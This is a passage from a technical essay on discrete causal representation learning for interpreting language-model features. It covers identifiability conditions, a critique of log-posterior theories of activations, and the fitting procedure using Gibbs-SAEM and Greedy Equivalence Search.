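The main technical argument for discrete variables is that their values can have a fixed meaning. Suppose a feature's average strength is twice a continuous latent variable $Z$. Replacing $Z$ with $Z'=10Z$ and the coefficient 2 with 0.2 leaves every prediction unchanged, so we cannot tell from the data whether a text's value is 3 or 30. In more flexible models, the scale can also be stretched unevenly without changing the predictions. According to results that Zhang and colleagues cite, the scale stays undetermined even in a fully linear model where the researcher can intervene on each latent variable separately.

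An on/off variable can't be rescaled. Its name is arbitrary. The choice of which value to call "on" would also be arbitrary, but the rule that turning parents on raises the score fixes it. Under the right conditions there are no other ambiguities, so everyone who fits the model to enough data will find that the variable is on for the same texts.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, smoothly stretching a scale either preserves the order of its values or reverses it, so comparisons such as "this text is more formal than that one" still hold once the scale's direction is fixed. Second, the discrete guarantee holds only if the variable behind the data is discrete. If that variable is graded, DCRL can still fit an on/off variable, and the fit can look excellent.

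Suppose texts vary in formality, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each of several features fires with a probability equal to the text's formality. Suppose we instead model formality as an on/off variable that is on in half the texts, with each feature firing about 79% of the time when it is on and 21% when it is off. With the exact rates, the two models give the same joint distribution for any three features. They first differ at four features, which all fire together in 20% of texts if formality is graded and 19.4% if it is on or off. In a table of 3,000 texts, that is 600 texts against 583, a gap that chance could easily produce. The difference is clear with ten features, which all fire together in 9.1% of texts if formality is graded and 4.7% if it is on or off.

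With more latent variables, DCRL could represent formality with two, "at least fairly formal" and "very formal". The second almost never occurs without the first, so the fitted latent graph would probably have an arrow between them. This arrow would only reflect how the model had divided a single scale.

Circular quantities fit even less well. If a latent variable has the twelve months as ordered levels, December and January are at opposite ends. Two on/off variables can divide the year into quarters, one on from January to June and the other from April to September. But shifting both by a month would describe the year just as well, so the boundaries are arbitrary. For graded or circular quantities, then, DCRL still has the arbitrary thresholds that Zhang and colleagues object to, but they are harder to notice because the fitting procedure sets them.

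### Next-token prediction and discrete concepts

There is also a theoretical argument that language models should represent discrete concepts in a simple way. Because models are trained to predict the next token, the argument goes, each activation should be approximately a weighted sum of log-posteriors. The posterior of a concept is its probability given the text so far, such as $P(\text{legal}\mid t)$ for a text $t$.

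The idea is easiest to see in a toy language model of two languages. Suppose "le" occurs only in French and "the" only in English. The probability that the next token is "le" is then the probability that the text is French, times the frequency of "le" in French. A language model computes its predictions from the activation $h(t)$ at its last layer and a fixed vector $u_y$ for each token $y$:

$$P(y\mid t)=\frac{e^{h(t)\cdot u_y}}{\sum_{y'}e^{h(t)\cdot u_{y'}}}.$$

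If the predictions are correct, comparing the two tokens gives

$$h(t)\cdot(u_{\text{le}}-u_{\text{the}})=\log\frac{P(\text{French}\mid t)}{P(\text{English}\mid t)}+\text{constant}.$$

One direction in the activation therefore tracks the log-odds of French exactly.

Liu, Gong and colleagues try to extend this to any set of discrete concepts. They assume that a latent state $z$ generates both the text so far and the next token, and that the two are independent given $z$. They also assume that the language model has learned the true next-token probabilities. The derivation starts from Bayes' rule, which holds for every state $z$:

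$$\log P(y\mid t)=\log P(z\mid t)+\log P(y\mid z)-\log P(z\mid t,y).$$

They average both sides over the states, weighting each state by $P(z\mid y)$, and subtract the same equation for a reference token $y_0$. This removes the denominator of the prediction formula, which is the same for every token, and leaves

$$h(t)\cdot(u_y-u_{y_0})=\sum_z\big[P(z\mid y)-P(z\mid y_0)\big]\log P(z\mid t)+c_y-r_y(t).$$

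The constant $c_y$ does not depend on the text. The remainder $r_y(t)$ collects the terms with $\log P(z\mid t,y)$. If the activation has $m$ entries, $m$ sufficiently different tokens give $m$ such equations, and solving them yields

$$h(t)\approx A\,\ell(t)+b,$$

where $\ell(t)$ lists the log-posteriors of all the states, and the table $A$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every text. The approximation requires the remainder to be negligible. For this, the paper assumes that the text and the next token together almost determine the latent state, and that $P(z\mid y)$ varies little among the chosen tokens. A further condition limits how much the choice of token can change $\log P(z\mid t,y)$.

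Because $\ell(t)$ has an entry for every state, ten on/off concepts give 1,024 log-posteriors, and no weighted sum of them gives the log-posterior of a single concept in general. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to close this gap with the stronger assumption that the text alone almost determines every concept. The probability of a state is then roughly the product of the probabilities of its parts, so its log-posterior is roughly a sum:

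$$\log P(\text{legal, obligation}\mid t)\approx\log P(\text{legal}\mid t)+\log P(\text{obligation}\mid t).$$

Ten concepts then need only 20 log-posteriors. The assumption is hard to accept early in a text, when the words so far could belong to a contract or a novel.

A more basic problem is that the assumption both proofs use to make the remainder vanish also shrinks the log-posterior part, which is supposed to remain. They assume that $P(z\mid y)$ hardly differs between tokens, but the weights on the log-posteriors are differences between these probabilities. In *Concept Component Analysis*, the lemma used to remove the remainder, as printed, actually shows that the log-posterior part goes to zero. Neither proof shows that this part stays larger than the remainder.

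Suppose we replace "le" and "the" in the toy model with two tokens that occur in both languages, one ten times as common in French and the other ten times as common in English. When the probability of French rises from 99% to 99.9%, its log-odds rise from 4.6 to 6.9, but the log-ratio of the two predictions rises only from 2.21 to 2.29. The exact relationship requires tokens that strongly distinguish the concepts, but the proofs assume the opposite.

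### How the papers test the result

The experiments test consequences of the theory rather than the theorem itself. In simulations, Liu and colleagues generated on/off concepts from random graphs, turned them into longer strings of on/off observations, and trained a small network to predict a hidden observation from the rest. The more observations the network was given, the more accurately a linear classifier could recover the concepts from its representations, in both sparser and denser graphs.

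For real language models, they used word pairs that differ in one of 27 concepts, such as "actor" and "actress" for gender. They computed the average difference between the two sides of each concept's pairs, and separately trained a linear classifier to tell the sides apart. In Llama and Pythia models, each concept's classifier pointed in roughly the same direction as that concept's difference vector, but not in the direction of the other concepts' vectors. This is consistent with the theory but does little to favor it over other explanations, because the classifier and the difference vector came from the same pairs and would tend to agree whenever a concept shifts activations in a consistent direction.

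*Concept Component Analysis* uses the theory to build an alternative to the SAE. Its encoder is linear apart from a normalisation step, and its sparsity penalty applies to an approximate exponential of each unit. Penalising the raw value would push units towards zero, but a log-posterior of zero means that a concept is certainly present. Liu and colleagues trained this method and three kinds of SAE on the last layer of five small language models, then compared the units with the output of linear classifiers for the same 27 concepts. The best version of their method reached average correlations of about 0.70–0.80, compared with 0.60–0.70 for the SAEs.

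Matching concepts to the best candidates among 32,768 units inflates those scores for both methods. The target also comes from a linear classifier on the same activations, so the comparison assumes that such a classifier recovers the log-posterior. On 113 other classification datasets with few training examples, the new method often scored higher than the SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant. It did better on nearly all of eight datasets whose test texts differed systematically from the training texts. These results suggest that log-posteriors are a useful target for finding concepts, at least at the last layer. The theory does not cover the middle layers, where researchers often train SAEs.

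If activations do encode log-posteriors, that would only partly support DCRL. The discrete variables would describe how the text arose, and the activations would hold graded estimates of them. Features that depend on the same estimate would vary together even among texts with the same latent state. Suppose half of all legal texts are obviously legal and half are borderline. If two features each fire in 95% of the obvious texts and 45% of the borderline ones, independently within each group, they fire together in 55% of legal texts. Independence given $Z_1$, which DCRL assumes, would predict 49%. The fit might then need another latent variable for how obviously legal the text is.

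## When the data determine the latent variables

In the clinic example, 10% of patients have flu, 12.5% have a fever, 16% have a cough and about 6% have both symptoms. A milder illness that affects 20% of patients would produce exactly the same table of symptoms if 52.5% of the patients with it had a fever and 56.5% had a cough, compared with 2.5% and 5.875% of everyone else. Because both models fit perfectly, seeing more patients would never distinguish them.

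A third symptom would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose 60% of flu patients have a sore throat, and 5% of the others do. We can still choose rates for the milder illness that match the frequency of every symptom and every pair of symptoms. But then all three symptoms occur together in 2.6% of all patients, compared with 3.4% under the flu explanation.

Measuring more features does not always determine the latent variables. Moran and Aragam give the classic example of factor analysis, in which each feature is a weighted sum of continuous factors plus noise. Suppose there are two independent factors, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, each with a standard normal distribution. Then $(Z_1+Z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(Z_1-Z_2)/\sqrt2$ are also independent and have the same distribution. A feature with weight 1 on $Z_1$ and 0 on $Z_2$ has weight 0.71 on each of the new factors, and the model's predictions do not change.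 Rotating the factors by any other angle also leaves the predictions unchanged, so infinitely many models fit equally well, however many features we measure.

On/off variables can't be rotated like this, but their states can be recoded. Two variables have four states, and there are 24 ways to assign those states to the four combinations of on and off. Most of these assignments change what the variables mean. *Learning latent causal graphs via mixture oracles* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2021) points out that two variables can also be merged into one with four values, or one split into two. DCRL avoids merging and splitting by fixing the number of variables and giving each two values, but it still has to deal with recoding.

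### Strict and generic identifiability

Let $\theta$ consist of the two graphs, the state probabilities and the coefficients that make up a DCRL model. Write $\theta\sim\theta'$ if the two models are the same after renaming the latent variables, where two latent graphs count as the same if they imply the same conditional independences. The names are arbitrary, so no data could determine them.

The model is strictly identifiable if, for all permitted $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

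$$P_\theta(X)=P_{\theta'}(X)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\theta\sim\theta'.$$

Generic identifiability allows exceptions only on a set of measure zero. For example, a feature with two parents and equal coefficients fires equally often whether only the first parent or only the second is on, so its activity can't be used to tell those two states apart. Pairs of equal coefficients form a line in the plane of possible pairs. A line has no area, so a randomly chosen pair almost surely doesn't fall on it.

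Zhang and colleagues argue that excluding such cases is as harmless as the usual assumption in causal inference that effects do not cancel exactly. That is reasonable with unlimited data, but in a finite table, cases close to the excluded ones also matter. If the feature has a starting value of −2.2 and coefficients of 2.0 and 2.1, it fires in 45% of rows in one state and 47.5% in the other. Telling these rates apart would take thousands of rows even if we could see the states.

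### The conditions of Theorem 1

The main theorem of Zhang and colleagues states that DCRL is generically identifiable under five conditions:

1. Every latent state has positive probability: $P(Z=z)>0$ for all $z\in\{0,1\}^K$.
2. The latent graph is faithful, meaning that every independence among the latent variables follows from the graph. This fails if, for example, one variable affects another along two routes that cancel exactly.
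3. Responses are monotone. Each feature's score is higher when all its parents are on than when any of them is off.
4. After some reordering of its rows, the measurement graph has the form

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}Q_1\\Q_2\\Q_3\end{pmatrix},$$

   where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are $K\times K$ tables with ones on the diagonal, and every column of $Q_3$ contains at least one 1.

5. No column of $Q$ contains another. For any two latent variables $Z_a$ and $Z_b$, some feature responds to $Z_a$ and not to $Z_b$, and some other feature does the reverse.

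There is also a technical condition on the features' distributions, which the usual Bernoulli, Poisson and Gaussian versions meet.

The six-feature example satisfies all of this. Its four states have probabilities between 8% and 48%. The two latent variables are dependent, as the arrow between them implies, and every feature's score rises from −2.2 to 2.2 when its parent comes on. For the fourth condition, features 1 and 2 form the first block, features 3 and 4 the second, and features 5 and 6 the rest:

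$$Q_1=Q_2=Q_3=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of the full table, $(1,0,1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,1,0,1)$, have no 1 in common, so neither contains the other.

The example is even strictly identifiable. Strict identifiability requires that each latent variable have two features in the first two blocks that respond only to it, which Moran and Aragam call anchor features, and that the remaining features distinguish every pair of states. Theorem 1 has a weaker condition because it allows a feature on the diagonal to respond to other latent variables too.

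### How the proof works

The first step sorts the features into three groups, following the blocks of $Q$. These groups play the parts of fever, cough and sore throat. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are patterns of firing in the three groups, then

$$P(a,b,c)=\sum_z P(z)\,N_1(a,z)\,N_2(b,z)\,N_3(c,z),$$

where $N_1(a,z)$ is the probability of pattern $a$ in the first group when the latent state is $z$. A three-way table of numbers like this is called a tensor. Kruskal's theorem gives conditions under which it breaks into such a sum in only one way, apart from the order of the terms. Here it is enough that in each of the first two groups the columns for the $2^K$ states are linearly independent, so that no state's pattern probabilities are a weighted sum of the others'. In the third group, no two states may have the same pattern probabilities.

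The ones on the diagonals make it possible to meet the first requirement. If each diagonal feature responded only to its own latent variable, the columns would be independent, provided each feature fired at different rates when that variable was on and off. The determinant that tests independence is therefore nonzero for at least one choice of coefficients. Zhang and colleagues use a property of smooth functions of this kind to conclude that the determinant is zero only on a set of coefficients of measure zero. For features with continuous values, they first divide the range into intervals.

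At this point the data have determined how many rows belong to each state and how each feature behaves there, but the states have no names. In the six-feature example, we would have this list:

| State | Probability | Features that fire at rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | none |
| B | 0.12 | 2, 4, 6 |
| C | 0.08 | 1, 3, 5 |
| D | 0.32 | all |

The second step recovers $Q$ by counting. A feature with $r$ parents has its highest score in $2^{K-r}$ states, because its parents must all be on and the other variables can be on or off. Feature 1 is at its highest rate in two of the four states, so it has one parent. Features 1 and 3 are both at their highest rates in the same two states, so together they have one parent, which they must share. Features 1 and 2 are both at their highest rates only in state D, so they have two parents between them. Counts for larger sets of features determine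 the rest of $Q$, up to the order of its columns.

The third step is to name the states. Consider states C and D, which differ only in features 2, 4 and 6. If $Z_1$ differed between them, features 1, 3 and 5 would change as well, so only $Z_2$ can differ. The same reasoning applies to every pair of states that differ in one variable. The proof needs the fifth condition here because, if all of $Z_1$'s child features were also children of $Z_2$, a change in $Z_1$ could go undetected when $Z_2$ also changed.

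With four latent variables, there are 16 states and about 21 trillion ways to name them. The third step leaves 384, which only rename the variables or swap the on and off values of some of them. The monotone condition rules out the swaps, because a flipped variable would make its features fire when it is off, so only the 24 ways of ordering the four names remain. The scores then determine the coefficients, and the state probabilities determine the latent graph as far as independence can determine it.

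### When one column contains another

Zhang and colleagues show that the fifth condition is necessary with an example that has four latent variables and 12 features. The features come in three identical blocks of four. In each block, the first feature responds only to $Z_1$, the second only to $Z_2$, the third to both $Z_1$ and $Z_3$, and the fourth only to $Z_4$. Each block therefore has ones on its diagonal, so the fourth condition holds. But $Z_3$ affects only features 3, 7 and 11, and $Z_1$ affects all of these too. We can therefore replace $Z_3$ with a variable $Z_3'$ that is on exactly when $Z_1$ and $Z_3$ agree. Suppose feature 3 has the score $-2+2Z_1+Z_3+Z_1Z_3$. Its firing rates are then:

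| $Z_1$ | $Z_3$ or $Z_3'$ | Rate, using $Z_3$ | Rate, using $Z_3'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 27% |
| 0 | 1 | 27% | 12% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 88% |

The feature is still most active when both parents are on, so the new coding is monotone too. Once we move the state probabilities to match, both models give the same distribution over all 12 features. This happens throughout a positive-volume region of coefficients, so even generic identifiability fails.

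The recoding can also add an arrow to the latent graph. If $Z_3$ is independent of $Z_1$ and is on 30% of the time, then $Z_3'$ is on 30% of the time when $Z_1$ is on and 70% of the time when $Z_1$ is off. The recoded model therefore needs an arrow between $Z_1$ and $Z_3'$, although the original model has none between $Z_1$ and $Z_3$ and both models fit any data equally well.

This recoding is impossible in the additive, or main-effects, version of DCRL. If $\beta_3$ is the coefficient of $Z_3$ and $\beta_{13}$ that of the interaction, the recoded interaction has coefficient $2\beta_3+\beta_{13}$. An additive model requires both interaction coefficients to be zero, which is possible only if $\beta_3$ is also zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove generic identifiability for this version without the fifth condition. They also relax the third condition by allowing individual coefficients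 to be negative, as long as each latent variable's coefficients sum to a positive number over all features.

This is the version they fit, so the weaker conditions are the ones that matter in practice. But these conditions help only if the features combine their parents additively. Suppose the true coefficients are −1 for $Z_3$ and 2.1 for the interaction. After recoding, they are 1 and 0.1, so the wrong variable looks almost perfectly additive and an additive fit would tend to choose it.

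### What the conditions require of a network's features

The fourth condition requires at least three child features for every latent variable, one in each block, and at least $2K+1$ features in total. Ten latent variables need at least 21 features, which a table of a hundred features easily provides. It is harder to guarantee three child features for each variable. If a variable has only two and is unrelated to the other latent variables, then, as with flu and two symptoms, we can't determine how common it is or how strongly it affects either feature. Removing near-duplicates from the table can leave a real variable with only two child features.

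The fifth condition rules out a variable that affects every feature in the table, since its column would contain all the others. Text length can be such a variable when each row covers a whole text, and so can the language of the text if every selected feature responds mainly to English. Controlling for the variable when building the table helps, and so does adding features that do not respond to it.

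Absorption can break the monotone condition. For example, a general animal feature that does not fire for dogs is most active when the animal variable is on and the dog variable is off. The additive version can still hold if enough other features respond positively to dogs.

Nested concepts such as "dog" and "animal" also break the first condition, because "dog" never occurs without "animal". Gu and Xu (2019), in *Identifiability of Hierarchical Latent Attribute Models*, study the same problem in educational tests, where one skill may be a prerequisite for another. In one of their examples, only six of the 16 combinations of four skills are possible. Their main model assumes that a pupil has a good chance of answering correctly only with every relevant skill. Under that rule, a feature that requires "dog" behaves identically to one that requires both "animal" and "dog", so the data cannot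 determine some entries of $Q$. Gu and Xu derive separate conditions for such hierarchies.

The seesaw pictures that Zhang and colleagues use to test DCRL also violate this condition. One ball is visible only when the left end of the seesaw is up, so four of the 16 latent states never occur. Zhang and colleagues still report that the fitted variables closely match the real ones, so recovery can succeed even when the condition fails and is no longer guaranteed.

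One variable with the ordered levels "no animal", "another animal" and "dog" solves the problem for dogs and animals. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for ordered levels. Mutually exclusive concepts are harder to handle. If every text is in at most one of ten languages, ten on/off variables can take only 11 of their 1,024 states, and languages have no natural order that would let one ordered variable replace them. Rare states are also a problem, because a state with a probability of 0.01% meets the theorem's conditions but probably won't appear in a table of 3,000 texts.

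Near-duplicate features violate a more basic assumption, that features are independent once the latent state is known. Suppose the table contains three semicolon detectors that make occasional, unrelated errors. A latent variable for semicolons then has the three child features the theorem requires, and the data determine it precisely. But identifiability means only that no other model of the same form fits equally well, so the variable may still be an artifact of the dictionary.

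The theorem also compares only models with the same $K$, so it can't show that a researcher who chose five latent variables should have chosen six. The conditions on $Q$ are easier to check. If a fitted model meets them and matches the distribution exactly, then outside the exceptional cases, any other model that meets the first three conditions and fits equally well is equivalent to it. But with a finite table, errors in the estimated $Q$ can make the conditions seem to hold when they don't.

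### Arrows that observation cannot orient

Even when all the conditions hold, the data determine the latent graph only up to its Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. The arrow in the six-feature example can therefore point either way. An arrow starting from $Z_2$ gives the same probabilities for the four states, with 44% of texts stating an obligation and 73% of those being legal, compared with 14% of the others.

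With three variables, some arrows have a fixed direction. The chains $Z_1\to Z_2\to Z_3$ and $Z_1\leftarrow Z_2\leftarrow Z_3$ and the fork $Z_1\leftarrow Z_2\to Z_3$ are equivalent, because in all three $Z_1$ and $Z_3$ are dependent but become independent once we know $Z_2$. In the graph $Z_1\to Z_2\leftarrow Z_3$, they are independent but become dependent once we know $Z_2$. This graph is a v-structure, meaning that two arrows point to the same variable from variables that no arrow connects. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures.

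How much remains undetermined depends on the graph. In the seesaw pictures, two balls independently affect the tilt, and the tilt affects whether another ball is visible. The two arrows into the tilt form a v-structure, which fixes their direction. The last arrow must point away from the tilt because reversing it would create new v-structures. Every arrow is therefore fixed. A chain of ten variables has ten equivalent versions, one for each possible starting variable. If all ten variables are directly linked, any of the 3.6 million possible orders gives an equivalent graph.

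### Other ways to make latent variables identifiable

Moran and Aragam describe two ways to make a model identifiable: restricting its form, or collecting data from several environments. DCRL restricts the model's form, as do Kivva and colleagues. The theory of Kivva and colleagues also uses discrete latent variables, but it assumes access to a "mixture oracle", a hypothetical procedure that takes any set of features and returns the number of distinct components in their joint distribution, along with the size and shape of each.

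If the features in the six-feature example took continuous values and formed clear clusters, feature 1 alone would show two clusters, features 1 and 3 together would also show two, and features 1 and 2 together would show four. In general, the number of clusters for a set of features is the product of the numbers of values that the features' parents can take. Comparing these counts across sets of features reveals the measurement graph, much as counting the highest scores does for DCRL.

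This theory is more general. The number of latent variables need not be known in advance, their values need not be ordered, and features may depend on their parents in almost any way. One of its examples recovers three on/off variables from three features, while Theorem 1 needs at least seven features. The theory still requires every state to have positive probability and no column of $Q$ to contain another. Even assuming faithfulness, it determines the latent graph only up to Markov equivalence.

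The oracle is the main obstacle for a table of on/off features. Feature 1 fires in 42% of rows, but we can't tell from its column alone whether the rows mix two groups with firing rates of 90% and 10% or all share a rate of 42%. Zhang and colleagues point out that the oracle therefore fails for many discrete measurements, and they avoid it by using the joint distribution of all the features. The theory of Kivva and colleagues may be the better fit for continuous neuron activations that form clear clusters.

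Continuous latent variables usually need the second approach. In *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026) explain that the general problem combines two difficulties. Observation leaves the direction of some arrows undetermined, even when the variables are known. The variables also cannot be recovered if the nonlinear mapping is unrestricted, even when they are independent and no arrows connect them. The paper's solution uses an observed action, an intervention label or the order of events in time. If each of these affects only a few latent variables, the pattern of effects helps to separate the variables, although some may remain mixed. The authors assume that latent variables do not affect one another within the same time step.

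Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2023), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions*, allow such effects but need an intervention on every latent variable. They also assume that the observations are a linear mixture of the latent variables, and that the variables affect one another in sufficiently nonlinear ways. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, while a soft one only changes how it responds to them. With either kind, they recover the whole latent graph, including every arrow's direction. With hard interventions, they also recover each variable up to its scale, but soft ones can leave some variables mixed together.

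DCRL needs only one table of ordinary observations, but it leaves the direction of some arrows undetermined and depends more heavily on its assumptions about how features respond. Applying Varici and colleagues' method to a language model would require a separate set of activations for each latent variable, with only that variable's mechanism changed. That is hard to arrange before anyone knows what the variables are.

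## Fitting the model

Zhang and colleagues take a table with $N$ rows and $J$ features, and a chosen number $K$ of latent variables, and fit the model in three stages. They estimate the state probabilities, the coefficients and the measurement graph in stage I, draw the artificial sample of latent states in stage II, and search for the latent graph in stage III.

### Stage I: state probabilities and coefficients

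Stage I looks for the parameters that make

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(X=x_i)-\sum_{j,k}\mathrm{pen}(\beta_{j,k})$$

as large as possible. The first term measures how probable the model makes the observed rows $x_i$, and the second charges for every arrow from a latent variable to a feature. The latent graph plays no part yet. Each of the $2^K$ states simply has its own probability, which can take any value.

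Expectation–maximisation (EM) fits the model by alternating between two steps until the parameters settle. The first step uses Bayes' rule and the current parameters to compute the probability of each of the $2^K$ latent states for every row. The second step uses those probabilities as weights to count the states and run one regression per feature, which gives new parameters. Gibbs-SAEM, a stochastic approximation to EM, samples one state for each row instead of computing all $2^K$ probabilities, and averages over many rounds to reduce the sampling noise.

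The starting point matters because any such method can get stuck at a local maximum, where no small change to the parameters improves the fit, although a better set of parameters exists elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues start from a singular value decomposition, which writes the table as a sum of patterns, ordered from largest to smallest. Each pattern has one weight per row and one per feature. Keeping only the largest patterns removes much of the noise. The algorithm then converts the smoothed entries to log-odds, subtracts each feature's average, and decomposes the result again into $K$ patterns.

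In the six-feature example, the larger of the two patterns would weight all six features about equally, and the smaller would contrast features 1, 3 and 5 with features 2, 4 and 6. Neither corresponds to a latent variable. The algorithm therefore uses Varimax to rotate the patterns until each has a few large weights and many near zero. In the example, this gives one pattern for each set of child features. The algorithm then deletes the small weights, flips signs so that each pattern's weights are positive on average, and initially counts a latent variable as on wherever its pattern is stronger than average.

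Each round then begins with a Gibbs sweep, which redraws every latent variable in every row while holding the row's other latent variables fixed. Write $z_{-k}$ for the values of those others. The odds that $Z_k$ is on are

$$\frac{P(Z_k=1,\,z_{-k})}{P(Z_k=0,\,z_{-k})}\;\prod_{j=1}^{J}\frac{P(x_j\mid Z_k=1,\,z_{-k})}{P(x_j\mid Z_k=0,\,z_{-k})}.$$

Features that do not depend on $Z_k$ contribute a factor of 1. Take a text in which $Z_2$ (obligation) is currently on and two of the three child features of $Z_1$ (legal) fire. The state probabilities favour a legal text by 0.32 to 0.12. The three features have probability $0.9\times0.9\times0.1=0.081$ if the text is legal and $0.1\times0.1\times0.9=0.009$ if it is not. The odds are therefore

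$$\frac{0.32}{0.12}\times\frac{0.081}{0.009}=24,$$

and the algorithm sets $Z_1$ to 1 with probability $24/25=0.96$. If $Z_2$ were off, the same firings would give odds of only $(0.08/0.48)\times9=1.5$, or a probability of 0.6. The algorithm then redraws $Z_2$ in the same way, using the new value of $Z_1$.

Zhang and colleagues make one sweep per round. So did Lee and Gu (2025) in *Deep Discrete Encoders*, which introduced this penalised algorithm for a related model, and they found that it cost little accuracy. After the sweep, the algorithm counts the share $\hat p(z)$ of rows now in each state and moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

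$$p_{\text{new}}(z)=(1-\theta_t)\,p_{\text{old}}(z)+\theta_t\,\hat p(z).$$

If the current estimate for legal texts with an obligation is 0.32, the sweep assigns 36% of rows to that category, and the step size $\theta_t$ is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.324. The step size shrinks each round, slowly enough that the estimate can still move any distance but fast enough that the noise averages out. Setting $\theta_t=1/t$ in round $t$ meets both conditions.

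The round ends with one penalised regression per feature, which predicts the feature from the sampled latent variables. It also averages over earlier rounds. One permitted penalty is the truncated lasso,

$$\mathrm{pen}(\beta)=\lambda\,\min\!\big(|\beta|/\tau,\,1\big),$$

which charges a flat fee $\lambda$ for any coefficient larger than a small threshold $\tau$. The usual SAE penalty keeps growing with a feature's strength and so shrinks strong features too. The flat fee leaves strong effects alone and only decides whether an arrow is worth having.

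Suppose a latent variable is on in half of 3,000 rows. If it raises a feature's firing rate from 10% to 90%, including the arrow improves the log-likelihood by about 1,100. If it raises the rate only from 10% to 12%, the average improvement is about 2. An arrow with no real effect still improves the log-likelihood by about 0.5 on average, because it fits noise. A penalty of 10 per arrow would remove both the weak arrow and the one with no effect, and it would take nearly 20,000 rows for the weak arrow's improvement to exceed the penalty. The entries of $Q$ are 1 where the final coefficient is not zero, so a missing arrow can mean either that there is no effect or that the effect is too weak to justify an arrow with the available rows.

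### Cost and guarantees

Exact EM takes on the order of $N\cdot J\cdot 2^K$ operations per round for the step that a Gibbs sweep does in about $N\cdot J\cdot K$. The sweep needs only this many because the algorithm stores each feature's current score for each row. When it flips $Z_k$, it adds or subtracts $\beta_{j,k}$ instead of recomputing the score. With 3,000 rows, 100 features and 20 latent variables, a sweep takes about 6 million operations, compared with 300 billion for exact EM.

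The state probabilities still form a table with $2^K$ entries, however, so the real limit on $K$ is the number of data rows. With 20 variables the table has more than a million entries, one per state, but 3,000 rows can occupy at most 3,000 states in any one sweep. A state that no row occupies loses probability in the update, which makes later sweeps less likely to assign a row to it.

Lee and Gu avoid the table by adding a second, smaller layer of latent variables above the first to model how the first layer's variables occur together. They fitted five layers, with 162 latent variables in the lowest, to 16,000 rows of 486 Gaussian features in 49 minutes on a laptop. Their method requires a more restrictive latent graph than DCRL does, because its arrows can run only from one layer to the next.

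Lee and Gu also proved the guarantee that Zhang and colleagues use for stage I. If the model is identifiable, $K$ is correct and some technical conditions hold, then as $N$ grows, the errors in the estimated parameters shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ and the chance of any mistake in $Q$ goes to zero. This requires $\lambda$ to grow with $N$, but more slowly than $\sqrt N$, a condition that doesn't determine the right $\lambda$ for 3,000 rows. The theorem also applies to the exact maximum of the penalised likelihood, which Gibbs-SAEM is not guaranteed to reach. Running it from several starting points and keeping the best result reduces the risk of missing the maximum.

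### From state probabilities to a latent graph

We search for a graph among artificial latent states drawn from the fitted probabilities, rather than giving each real row its most probable state, because noisy features would make some of those assignments wrong. In the six-feature example, using the most probable states would put 9.7% of rows in the state "legal, no obligation", whose true probability is 8%. In a chain $Z_1\to Z_2\to Z_3$, errors in the assigned values of $Z_2$ would also leave some dependence between $Z_1$ and $Z_3$ unexplained, so the search would tend to add a false arrow between them. The fitted state probabilities do not have this problem because the model allows for features that misfire.

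Stage III runs Greedy Equivalence Search (GES), a standard method for finding causal graphs, on the artificial sample. GES starts with no arrows and moves between Markov equivalence classes. In its forward phase, it repeatedly makes the single addition that most improves a score, stopping when no addition helps. In its backward phase, it makes deletions in the same way. The backward phase is necessary because later additions can make an earlier arrow superfluous. For example, if $Z_1$ affects $Z_4$ only through $Z_2$ and $Z_3$, GES may link $Z_1$ directly to $Z_4$ before it has added both of the real routes.

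The score is BDeu (Bayesian Dirichlet equivalent uniform), the log-probability of the sample under a graph, averaged over a prior on the graph's conditional probabilities. For a large sample of $M$ rows it is close to

$$\text{maximum log-likelihood}-\frac{d}{2}\log M,$$

where $d$ is the number of free probabilities in the graph. Linking $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ in the six-feature example takes one more free probability. With 3,000 artificial rows, the arrow improves the log-likelihood by about 557 and costs 4, so GES adds it. The reverse arrow has exactly the same score, because BDeu treats all the graphs in an equivalence class alike, so GES leaves the link without a direction. Orienting it would take extra assumptions about how each variable arises from its causes, such as a limit on how complex the random noise can be, as *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains.

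### How many artificial rows to draw

Drawing millions of artificial rows would be a mistake, even though it takes almost no compute, because GES counts every row as new evidence and the artificial rows contain no information beyond the original $N$.

Suppose two latent variables are independent. Errors of about $1/\sqrt N$ in the estimated state probabilities make the two variables slightly dependent in the fitted distribution. Up to a constant factor, this dependence adds about $M/N$ to the benefit of a false arrow, while the penalty for the arrow grows like $\log M$. For the penalty to outweigh this benefit as $N$ grows, $M$ must grow more slowly than $N\log N$. Under this condition and those of stage I, Zhang and colleagues prove that GES finds the correct equivalence class with probability approaching 1 as $N$ grows.

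In practice, far fewer than $N\log N$ rows can be too many. For $N=3{,}000$, $N\log N$ is about 24,000. Even if stage I estimated the probabilities as accurately as it could with the latent states visible, a false arrow between two isolated variables would score better than no arrow about 5% of the time with 3,000 artificial rows, 13% with 9,000 and 33% with 30,000. With 3,000 real observations of the latent variables, this would happen only 0.5% of the time.

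The experiments of Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this. They measured errors by the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edge changes needed to correct the estimated graph. For a chain of ten latent variables and 7,000 rows of binary data, the average SHD was 2.9 with $N$ artificial rows, 4.9 with $2N$ and 7.3 with $3N$. Adding more artificial rows reduced the error in a few settings, such as a seven-variable graph with 3,000 rows of Gaussian data, but usually increased it. They recommend $M=N$ but leave the best value of $M$ as an open question.

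### Simulations

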